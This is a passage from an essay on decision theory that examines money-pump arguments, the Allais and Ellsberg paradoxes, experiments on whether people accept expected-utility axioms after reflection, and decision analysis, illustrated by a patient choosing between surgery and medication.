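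The reply from the defender of independence works only if a person must meet both standards. Each sounds reasonable, but someone who consistently follows one of them is already pursuing her ends in a recognizable sense. The defender still has to explain what she has failed to do.

### Allais's choices and the fear of death

The walker's trouble came from comparing two gambles with what they contain. Allais's choices don't include that comparison, so Gustafsson constructs a separate money pump for them. Suppose someone prefers A to B when each is mixed with a good third prize, but prefers B to A when each is mixed with a chance of getting nothing. A fair coin decides which pair she faces, and in each case she starts with the option she likes less. She would pay to swap it whichever way the coin lands. Taken together, the two swaps leave her overall chance of each prize unchanged, but she has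 paid a fee. If she foresees this, she pays a smaller fee in advance to stop the offers.

This money pump works only if the agent agrees that a gamble gets worse when every prize shrinks and the chances stay the same. Buchak's formula also implies this, so her followers can't reject that assumption and would most likely have to challenge separability instead.

Continuity is harder to defend in this way. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Gustafsson can show that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, no matter how small. The payment looks excessive, but she gets something she wants for it, so it isn't a sure loss. He also describes a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. It satisfies the other three axioms, and no one can lead a person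 who follows it into a sure loss.

### When neither option is better

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the usual form of independence all rely on completeness. But a charity director who can either teach 200 people to read or enable 20 people to live to sixty may have incomplete preferences. She doesn't prefer either project, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, making one project slightly worse would lead her to prefer the other, yet she still has no preference between teaching 199 people and saving 20.

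Suppose she is about to teach 200 people to read. A donor lets her switch to saving 20 lives, and then to teaching 199 people. Neither switch goes against her preferences, but together they leave one person unable to read for no gain. She isn't bound to make either switch, though, and a cautious director would refuse the first because it might lead to a worse result and can't lead to one she prefers.

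Gustafsson uses this caution to build a pump that forces her to lose. She starts with the project for 200 readers, and the donor announces four steps:

1. She can reduce it to 199 readers, and the donor will leave.
2. Otherwise, she can reduce it to 198, and he will leave.
3. Otherwise, she can switch to saving 20 people, and he will leave.
4. Otherwise, she must choose between teaching 200 people and saving 19.

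At the last step she might choose either option, since she prefers neither. So at the third step she switches to saving 20 people, because if she refuses she might save only 19, and she can't get anything she prefers to saving 20. At the second step she might therefore end up either teaching 198 people or saving 20. So at the first step she agrees to teach 199, because if she refuses she might teach only 198, and she can't get anything she prefers to teaching 199. Yet she could have taught 200 by refusing every switch.

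Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that there is a sound argument of this kind for completeness. Writers on AI safety had claimed there were theorems proving that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, and had used such arguments to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. He points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions that may be false.

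To avoid this, he proposes never choosing anything one likes less than an option one has already turned down. Once the director has passed up saving 20 people, she won't choose to save 19, so at the last step she keeps the 200 readers. Similarly, she won't choose 198 readers once she has passed up 199. She can foresee all this at the start, so she can safely refuse the first offer. Unlike the resolute walker, she never has to act against a preference, because the policy only decides between options when she has no preference between them.

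The policy gives the agent a reason to refuse when an exploiter tries to swap such options. One reader overlooked this in replying that he could swap them whenever it suited him, since she wouldn't object. Another asked how always choosing B over a reduced A from now on differs from coming to prefer B. The difference shows up in other situations. A director who never had the chance to teach 200 people can still choose teaching 199 over saving 20. But within a single series of choices, the agent's behaviour may look just like that of someone with complete preferences. A third reader suggested describing such an agent as picking a utility function at random before the series begins and then following it.

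Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, which Rabinowicz described in 1995, of following a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy. But he sees nothing irrational in choosing to save 19 people at the last step. The director passed up that option earlier only because saving 20 was better, and she can no longer save 20.

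He may be right that nothing forbids her to do it. But the money pump has to show that her incomplete preferences are irrational, and she can keep them and avoid the loss by following a policy that conflicts with none of them. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse risky first steps even if she is certain she will follow the policy, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. This seems too strict, since someone who knows she reliably keeps to a policy has little reason to guard against breaking it.

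He has a better answer to the complaint that completeness demands too much. He says that preferring one option to another means being disposed to rank it higher if one compared them. A person therefore doesn't need a stored opinion about every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't need a stored answer to every sum. But the director has compared her two projects carefully and still doesn't rank either as at least as good as the other.

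### People no one can pump

The professor could escape the dean by refusing to deal with him. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, observes that the long-standing objections show how a person can avoid exploitation without removing whatever is irrational in her preferences. He argues that parallel objections apply to a newer version of the money pump, in which the trades don't take place one after another. Gustafsson agrees that it doesn't matter whether the professor ever meets such a dean. He thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on her luck in the situations she meets, so it is enough that the pump is possible.

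If that is right, the professor has to change her preferences, but the argument doesn't determine how. She could break the cycle by deciding either that rank matters more than $1,000 or that even $500 outweighs a step in rank. To choose between these, she has to think about which post would be better for her.

*Money pumping*, an online post, sketches a proof of the converse, that a person who satisfies independence can't be led into a sure loss. If she trades one lottery for another that she prefers, and both depend on the same draw, then at least one result of the draw leaves her better off than if she hadn't traded. Whoever trades with her therefore can't be certain of bringing her back to where she started with less money.

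This protects the walker who is 80% sure of rain but makes every choice as if she were 10% sure. Her preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. She is also safe from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose betting prices break the laws of probability. For example, someone who pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it either rains or stays dry but very cold, and sells a separate $1 ticket on each possibility for 30 cents, loses 10 cents whatever happens. The walker's prices obey the laws of probability, because she treats rain as 10% likely and dry weather as 90% likely.

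So she will gladly accept 15 cents for a ticket that pays the buyer $1 if it rains. By her own beliefs, she loses an average of 65 cents per ticket. But she keeps the 15 cents if it stays dry, so her loss is not certain.

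## Experiments on whether people accept the axioms after reflection

Savage felt uncomfortable as soon as he noticed that his preferences were inconsistent, and this was enough to make him give them up without the threat of a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among the arguments for expected utility, the idea that each axiom is obviously right on its own. If that is true, other thoughtful people should react as Savage did. Experimenters have tested this by showing people that their choices break an axiom and asking whether they want to change anything.

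### Allais's two choices

Many of these experiments use choices like those Allais devised. In one version, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets and wins the amount in the table. She chooses first between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
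| D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain and another $100 doesn't seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C, because a 33% chance feels much like a 34% chance and D pays more.

No utility function fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B and maximizes expected utility must have

u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400).

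Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

This is the reverse of what her first choice required. In the last column of the table, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B to D. Savage's P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Buchak's risk-weighted rule permits the common pattern of preferring A to B but D to C.

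Allais put a version with much larger prizes to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage chose as most people do. Savage later arranged the tickets in a table like this one. In each choice, the tickets in the last column paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them and asked which option he would prefer if one of the other tickets were drawn. That left a choice between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second.

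Savage thought he had corrected an error. He granted that in one sense preferences can't be mistaken, but added that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference in the total seems trifling. The man then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

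The table persuades only someone who is willing to ignore the last column, which is what P2 requires. Allais could reply that the last column matters because it makes A completely safe but doesn't make C safe. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces the deadlock to different ideas of what an axiom is. Savage treated his axioms as general characterizations, while Allais treated them as empirical claims that observations could refute.

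Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, relate Savage's correction to the claim of some behavioural economists that they can identify what people who break the axioms really prefer. His example gives that claim little support, because reversing his first choice instead of his second would also have made him consistent, and he decided which to reverse by his own taste alone. An observer who knew only the two original choices couldn't have worked out which one was the error.

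### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a problem that challenges Savage's account of credences. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When the prize is the same, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

The first preference fits Savage's theory only if the person thinks red is more likely than black. The second fits only if they think black is more likely than red, since yellow wins under both bets. So no credences fit both preferences, whatever the prize is worth. Buchak's rule can't accommodate them either, because it also gives each colour a single credence and never ranks the less likely of two bets for the same prize higher. People seem to want to know the odds they are betting at, and P2 doesn't allow their choices to depend on that.

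*On rereading Savage* (2021) treats both problems as ways to show what the axioms imply, not as reasons to dismiss them. Savage's position was less rigid than his published work suggests. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) uses archives to show that he defended his axioms as a normative standard against Ellsberg's example but was willing to consider a more realistic system.

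### Arguing with the subjects

Kenneth MacCrimmon published one of the first experiments of this kind in 1968. He gave business executives decisions in which he expected them to break several of the axioms, discussed the results with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count his study among those in which people often changed their answers to fit the axioms more closely. But an executive discussing his answers with an expert on decisions may change them to avoid looking foolish. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, criticize the early studies for guiding subjects in this way, using small samples, and offering weak incentives or none.

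In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. Their 29 subjects made a pair of Allais choices for imaginary money. Those who had broken Savage's axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. When they all chose again, few changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. If subjects had simply wanted to please the experimenters, more of them would have switched.

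Bayle and colleagues cite a recent replication at the University of Osnabrück that used 147 subjects and real money. At first, 60 subjects broke the axiom and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. But 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violators rose from 60 to 61.

Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers to obey the axiom, while Allais's argument persuaded 36% of its readers to switch to the pattern he defended. But half of the people Savage's argument persuaded had started by choosing the risky option in the first pair and the safe one in the second, a pattern that nobody defends. Many subjects who had a respectable reason for violating the axiom continued to do so. By the end, 50 of the 61 violators had chosen as Allais expected.

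### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted subjects to judge their own choices by a standard they had picked themselves. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and explained six axioms with diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each axiom, subjects could either leave a choice to the rule or make it themselves, and the result might determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, to check that subjects weren't accepting every rule they were shown. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will choose C over A.

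Subjects then chose among lotteries in 33 problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. For each one, she could drop the rule, change her choices, do both, or change nothing.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, between 82% and 90% of subjects accepted each axiom, while about one in ten accepted the opposite of a typical axiom. Accepting an axiom didn't make subjects more likely to obey it. Those who had accepted one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that may be due to chance. When choices conflicted with an axiom, which happened 468 times, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are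 mistakes by the subjects' own standards, though they warn against generalizing too far.

The 47% is an average over six very different axioms. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and pasta also pick fish when the pasta runs out. Subjects changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with this axiom and in 66% of conflicts with transitivity. They did so much less often in conflicts with independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 people.

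| Response to a conflict | Independence, laboratory | Its opposite, laboratory | Independence, online | Its opposite, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it standing | 47% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 34% | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

Online participants accepted independence far more often than its opposite, 75% against 25%. But once they had accepted a rule, they were exactly as willing to change their choices to follow independence as to follow its opposite, so their revisions give no sign that they were more committed to independence.

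Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data so that people who broke an axiom many times didn't count more than others. They found clear evidence that subjects revised more often for an axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then ran a new experiment on the second axiom with 451 people and confirmed the original findings, but the effects were smaller. Their results matter because 55 of the 86 later papers they reviewed cite Nielsen and Rehbeck for the general idea that violations are mistakes people are willing to correct.

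### Why the designs give different answers

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize a violation of independence even after an explanation, because the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries. That would explain why subjects left so many conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may also explain some of them, since subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance.

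Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may also have made the axioms look better than they are. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, collect several criticisms of this kind. An axiom looks sensible when shown next to its absurd opposite, and the diagrams gave no hint of why anyone might want to break it. A subject who learns that her choices conflict with a rule she has just accepted may also change them to avoid appearing inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that she could equally well drop the rule, and that she has less reason to be embarrassed when the advice is her own than when an expert corrects her. But dropping the rule means admitting that she was wrong about a general principle, which may be harder than changing one small bet.

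Herweg and colleagues changed the design to address these criticisms. They left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and had all 237 subjects review every decision, including those with no conflict. One of their four axioms, branch independence, is close to P2. Under this axiom, if two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both must not change the preference between them. Only 40% of subjects accepted it at the start, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

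They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, rising to 91% for branch independence.

"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. A subject who preferred to make her own decisions at the start, paid little attention afterwards and changed nothing would count as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues point out that in 29% of the intentional cases, subjects had changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment, so those people at least had thought about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias. They let subjects revise only choices that broke a rule the subjects had accepted, so their results leave out anyone who rejected independence from the start and knowingly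 broke it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91% to 62.5%.

The way the experimenters displayed the lotteries also made a large difference to one axiom. Here is one of the problems that Herweg and colleagues used:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

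Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first lottery stochastically dominates the second, so even Buchak's rule ranks it higher. Yet a subject who looks at the last column may fear getting nothing when she could have had €30. When the display matched up prizes this way, 52% of subjects chose a dominated lottery at least once. None of the 112 other subjects, who saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and chances, ever chose one.

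The matched display may hide that one lottery is better, or it may show people what they would have won by choosing differently, which they reasonably care about. If the second explanation is right, the subjects who saw only a list lacked information that mattered to them, and their perfect record is no evidence that they accepted the axiom.

### Regret as part of the outcome

Broome would deal with such cases as he dealt with the buyer comparing three cars, by including whatever matters to the person in the description of the outcomes. In Allais's first choice, he would describe the outcome of taking B and drawing ticket 1 as getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400, rather than just getting nothing.

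Suppose her utilities equal the dollar amounts, except that this painful outcome has a utility of −1,000. The expected utilities are then:

- A: 2,400
- B: (0.01 × −1,000) + (0.33 × 2,500) + (0.66 × 2,400) = 2,399
- C: 0.34 × 2,400 = 816
- D: 0.33 × 2,500 = 825

She prefers A to B and D to C, and she maximizes expected utility both times.

The new description works only if she minds having given up a *certainty* and doesn't much mind having merely picked the wrong one of two gambles. If the pain comes from knowing that the other option would have paid $2,400, she will also feel it when she takes D and draws ticket 1, because C pays $2,400 on that ticket. The value of D then drops to 815, and she should choose C. Changing the size of the pain wouldn't help, since it has to count for more than 900 to make A better than B and less than 900 to keep D better than C.

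Critics object that this remedy leaves the axioms without content, as it threatened to do with the money pumps. If any detail can count, no preferences can violate P2, so nobody can use it to test whether they are consistent.

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, a limit like the one Gustafsson applied to the mother's coin toss. This gives the axioms back some content, but someone now has to decide whether it is rational to mind giving up a certainty. Herweg and colleagues note that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1982 that avoiding regret is rational, and that others still dispute this. The axioms can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can tell whether a choice breaks them until it is settled.

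A more permissive limit would count whatever the person herself cares about, provided there is evidence of it apart from the choice in question. If she would pay not to find out which ticket she drew, or still talks about a safe offer she turned down years ago, she did not make up her regret to explain the choice. This limit keeps the axioms testable without requiring anyone to judge her feelings, but it also counts feelings that many people would call silly.

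Either limit creates a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences over every possible lottery. If one outcome is "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400", the person must rank lotteries that include this outcome even when nobody has offered her $2,400. Such lotteries are impossible, like Savage's impossible acts, so she can only pretend to have preferences about them.

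### Embarrassment as a test of rationality

Gilboa has proposed a standard of rationality that fits these experiments well. Behaviour that breaks an axiom is irrational for someone if she is embarrassed and wants to change it once an analyst explains the violation, and rational for her if she understands the explanation and is content to carry on. By this standard, Savage's first answers in Paris were irrational for him, although the same answers were rational for Allais.

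The standard helps theorists decide how to respond when people break an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck quote Gilboa's view that theorists can either "bring the theory closer to reality", by describing what people do, or "bring reality closer to the theory", by persuading people to follow the axiom. Persuasion is worthwhile only if people come to accept the axiom. Among the axioms tested so far, transitivity seems a better candidate for persuasion than independence.

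But the test can be wrong in both directions. Someone who doesn't follow the explanation will feel no embarrassment, and the analyst will wrongly call her rational. Someone else may feel embarrassed merely because an economist has told her that she contradicted herself. Better understanding doesn't clearly lead people to accept independence either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if careful thought led people to Savage's view.

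The test also relies on reflection to settle the matter, but in many of these experiments people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in 2009 that this is natural. A person may follow the rule in one case and her judgement of the case in another without giving up either for good, much as someone can believe in keeping promises and occasionally think it right to break one.

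Even if everyone accepted an axiom, that wouldn't prove that reason requires it. A quarter of the online subjects accepted the opposite of independence, a rule that requires a person to choose the mixture containing the option she likes less. Nobody would take their acceptance as a reason to follow that rule. If we dismiss these subjects as confused, we are relying on reasons that don't depend on how many people agree, and defenders of independence need such reasons too.

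A person's acceptance of an axiom is a stronger basis for criticizing her own choices than other people's. If a woman has thought about independence, accepts it and then chooses A and D, she has broken her own standard, and a friend can tell her so without first proving that the standard binds everyone. Savage applied his postulates to his own choices in this way. The friend can't make the same criticism of a woman who understands the axiom and rejects it because she values certainty. Learning that 83% of a group of students accepted independence gives her a reason to reconsider, but not a reason to change her mind.

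## Decision analysis: using simple preferences to settle hard choices

Someone who accepts the axioms can use them to make new choices as well as to find fault with past ones. People often have no view about a hard choice but firm preferences between simple gambles, and the axioms let them use those preferences to settle the hard choice. Professional decision analysts rely on this method. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe the axioms as assumptions that people regard as "providing logical guidance for their decisions". Howard Raiffa, in his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis*, advised readers to break a difficult problem into small ones, think clearly about each, and use logic to combine the answers.

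Decision analysis is the best reply to Peterson's objection that the theory can't help a person until she has ranked her acts. It also fits Savage's hope of making complicated decisions depend on simpler ones.

### Surgery or medication

Suppose a patient is in moderate pain and has trouble walking. She can have an operation or take medication, and if she survives she will live for about another 24 years. Her doctors give her these chances:

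| | Full health | Continued pain | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Medication | 45% | 55% | 0% |

She doesn't know which treatment she prefers. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who gave decision analysis its name, reduced the method to five rules, which Vaniver preferred to Peterson's axioms in the discussion of *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*. The patient can apply them in turn:

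1. **Probability.** She lists what might happen under each treatment and how likely it is.
2. **Order.** She ranks the outcomes. Full health is best and death is worst.
3. **Equivalence.** She finds a gamble between full health and death that is exactly as good as continued pain.
4. **Substitution.** She replaces continued pain with that gamble wherever it occurs.
5. **Choice.** Each treatment now leads only to full health or death, so she takes the one with the higher chance of full health.

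For the equivalence rule, the analyst asks her to imagine a cure that either works completely or kills her at once. She would accept it if it had a 95% chance of working and refuse it at 40%. The analyst narrows the range from both ends until she can't decide, which happens at 70%. This question is known as a standard gamble. It gives continued pain a utility of 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. After the substitution, the chances of full health are:

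- surgery: 0.60 + (0.30 × 0.7) = 0.81
- medication: 0.45 + (0.55 × 0.7) = 0.835

So she should take the medication. The margin is small, and an analyst would next check how much each input could vary without changing the advice.

Both treatments give her at least a 45% chance of full health and a 30% chance of continued pain. They differ only in the remaining 25%, where medication leaves her in pain and surgery gives her a 15% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Within that 25%, surgery is equivalent to a cure that works 60% of the time and otherwise kills her. If she accepts independence, she can ignore everything the treatments share, and her decision depends on whether she would accept such a cure. She would need a 70% chance of success, so she chooses medication. She didn't have to be sure about the 70%, because any threshold above 60% leads to the same choice.

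The choice also depends on the doctors' estimates. Hospital records may show ten deaths in every hundred operations, but this patient is fitter than most. The analyst can ask the surgeon whether she is more or less likely to die from the operation than he is to draw a black ball from an urn of 100 balls, and repeat the question with different numbers of black balls. If the chance of continued pain after surgery stays at 30%, any reduction in the risk of death adds to the chance of full health, and surgery becomes the better choice once the risk of death is below 7.5%. If the surgeon can only place that risk between 6% and 10%, the patient still can't choose, but she knows which estimate to ask him to improve.

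I think this answers Peterson's objection for a patient like her, who started with no preference between the treatments and ended with one. The gamble she had to judge was simpler than the real choice, but it may not have been easier, since few people have ever considered what risk of death they would accept to be rid of pain.

### Different questions, different utilities

Analysts commonly measure a utility in two ways. They can fix a sure outcome and ask which probability makes a gamble equally good, as in the standard gamble, or fix the gamble and ask which sure outcome is equally good. If a man says that $80 for certain is as good as an even chance of $200, he should answer 50% when later asked what chance of $200 is as good as a certain $80.

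Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking each subject one kind of question and later the matching question of the other kind. They found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. The size of the mismatch depended on how cautious the subject was at first and whether the questions concerned gains or losses. Random errors could distort the utilities, but could not produce the pattern they observed.

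An attitude to risk that violates independence can't explain this mismatch. Both questions are about the same pair of options, so even someone who follows Buchak's rule should answer them consistently. Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is that subjects treat the fixed $80 as if they already had it. The gamble then looks like a chance to win another $120 or lose $80, and because people dislike losses, they demand better odds.

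Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found a second problem in 1986. When subjects named a sure amount they valued as much as a gamble, the resulting utilities depended on the probability used in the gamble. They recommended having subjects compare two gambles instead, so that neither option was certain.

In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) compared five methods of measuring utility in health, the field of most applied decision analyses. They paid 65 economics students at the University of Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, with a different method in each. One of the two health states was much like our patient's, with moderate pain and anxiety and some difficulty in walking, washing and dressing. The table gives the median answers for 24 years in this state. The utilities are calculated from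 those medians, on the assumption that every year of life is worth the same.

| What the students had to state | Median answer | Utility of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years that, at the chance each student gave in the standard gamble, match 24 years in the state for certain | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Chance of 24 healthy years that matches 24 years in the state for certain (the standard gamble) | 68% | 0.68 |
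| Years in the state for certain that match the standard gamble | 27 years | 0.60 |
| Chance of 24 healthy years that matches a 35% chance of 24 years in the state | 17% | 0.49 |
| Healthy years that, at a 35% chance, match a 35% chance of 24 years in the state | 11 years | 0.46 |

In every gamble, the alternative was death. According to expected utility theory, all five utilities should be equal. For our patient, a utility above 0.6 favours medication and one below 0.6 favours surgery, so her treatment could depend on which question the analyst asked.

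The two methods that compare gambles with gambles gave similar results, which supports McCord and de Neufville's recommendation. But this agreement depends on treating every year as equally valuable. When Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped that assumption, the results of these two methods also differed significantly. The gap between 0.68 and 0.49 is more reliable, because neither figure depends on how people value extra years.

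### Correcting the answers

An analyst can think people ought to maximize expected utility without believing that they do. But the standard gamble gives the right utility only if the patient weighs outcomes by their probabilities when she answers. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) therefore proposed correcting people's answers before using them. The corrections come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, in which people distort probabilities and give losses more weight than gains.

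We can apply the correction to the patient's 70%. She thinks of continued pain as her starting point, so a cure would be a gain of 1 − u and death a loss of u, where u is the utility of continued pain. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, she treats a 70% chance of a gain as about 53% and a 30% chance of a loss as about 33%, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. She is indifferent when

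0.53 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.33 × u,

which makes u about 0.42. Surgery then scores 0.73 and medication 0.68, so the advice changes to surgery.

In the 2001 experiment, this correction removed the discrepancy between the two common methods. It worked less well for the five methods in Murcia. For the state in the table, seven of the ten differences between pairs of methods were significant without any correction, and seven still were with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Fitting the estimates to the students' own answers reduced the number to four. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that prospect theory fitted the data best, but no theory they tried explained all of the data.

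The correction also assumes that the distortions are mistakes. That seems fair for the extra weight on losses, because what counts as a loss can change with the wording of the question. It is less clear for the weighting of probabilities, which Buchak regards as a reasonable attitude to risk. Suppose our patient weighs risk as the anxious walker does, by squaring, and has no special aversion to losses. Her 70% then gives continued pain a utility of 0.49. An analyst who works this out and then compares expected utilities will recommend surgery, by 0.75 to 0.72. By her own rule, medication scores 0.49 + (0.45² × 0.51) = 0.593 and surgery (0.9² × 0.49) + (0.6² × 0.51) = 0.581, so she should take the medication. The analyst has measured her utility correctly but left her caution out of the recommendation, and he can defend that only by arguing that her caution is irrational.

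Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker offer their corrected utilities for cases where the analyst can't discuss the biases with the person. An analyst who can might show our patient that her answers conflict. Suppose she gives 70% in the standard gamble but, like the median student, finds a 35% chance of continued pain only as good as a 17% chance of full health. By independence, her first answer implies that the matching chance should be 0.35 × 0.7 = 24.5%. As with the traveller's two tickets, the axioms require her to revise at least one answer but don't determine which. She should take the medication if she keeps the 70%, and have surgery if she keeps the 17%. To decide, she has to think again about how bad the pain is and how much certainty matters to her.

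### Several objectives at once

So far, the treatments have differed only in the patient's chances of ending up healthy, in pain or dead. Many medical decisions also affect how long people live, and a standard gamble for every combination of health and lifespan would take a very long time. With five states of health, ten lifespans and death, the patient would have to make 49 separate judgements.

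To address this problem, Ralph Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) looked for conditions under which a person can judge each objective separately and combine the results with a simple formula. One such condition is that her preferences between gambles on one objective don't depend on the levels of the others. In medicine, analysts often go further and multiply a number for the quality of life by a number for its length. If continued pain scores 0.7 on a scale where full health is 1, and ten years scores 0.6 on a scale where the longest lifespan is 1, ten years in pain has a utility of 0.42. The 49 judgements then reduce to 13, four for health and nine for lifespan.

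The axioms of expected utility don't imply that people value their lives this way, so analysts have to test whether they do. If the formula is right, a person should name the same probability in the standard gamble whatever the lifespan. In Murcia, the median probability for the state in the table rose from 58% for 13 years to 68% for 24 years and 72% for 38 years, a larger rise than chance could explain. When students compared one gamble with another, the medians were 16%, 17% and 17%, which fits the formula.

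Bleichrodt and colleagues also had to exclude 19 of the 65 students from the analysis of a worse state, in which people couldn't work or study. Those students' choices implied that they didn't always want more years of such a life. The multiplication formula can't represent someone who would welcome ten years in that condition but not thirty, although the axioms allow this preference. An analyst who used the formula to check that person's answers would wrongly judge them inconsistent, because the formula assumes more than the axioms do.

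### Filling gaps in preferences

Our patient had no preference between the treatments until the end. Jeffrey's condition allows this gap if her preferences are *coherently extendible*, meaning she could fill it without breaking the axioms. The answers she is sure of may leave her in any of three positions.

| What she is sure of | Possible utilities for continued pain | Complete rankings that keep her answers |
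|---|---|---|
| She would refuse the imagined cure at 65% and accept it at 90%. | between 0.65 and 0.90 | All favour medication. |
| She would refuse it at 50% and accept it at 80%. | between 0.50 and 0.80 | Some favour surgery and some medication. |
| She needs exactly 70%, and finds a 35% chance of continued pain as good as a 17% chance of full health. | none | There are none. |

With this condition, an analyst can therefore work with rough answers and distinguish a person who hasn't made up her mind from one who has contradicted herself. If the person is sure only that she would refuse at 50% and accept at 80%, she can choose either treatment without breaking an axiom.

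When every complete ranking favours medication, Jeffrey's condition rules out preferring surgery, because no complete ranking could then include all the patient's preferences. But it doesn't require her to prefer medication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists think rationality restricts only the judgements a person actually holds, and doesn't require her to form new ones. The patient could answer the questions about the imagined cure, form no preference between the treatments, and have the operation, and her preferences would still be coherently extendible.

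To criticize her, the analyst needs a further principle, that people should not choose an option if it ranks lower than an alternative under every acceptable way of completing their preferences. Anyone who accepts the axioms and has to choose will probably accept this principle too. But it is about how people should act on their preferences, while the axioms cover only how those preferences fit together.

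### Dantzig's diet

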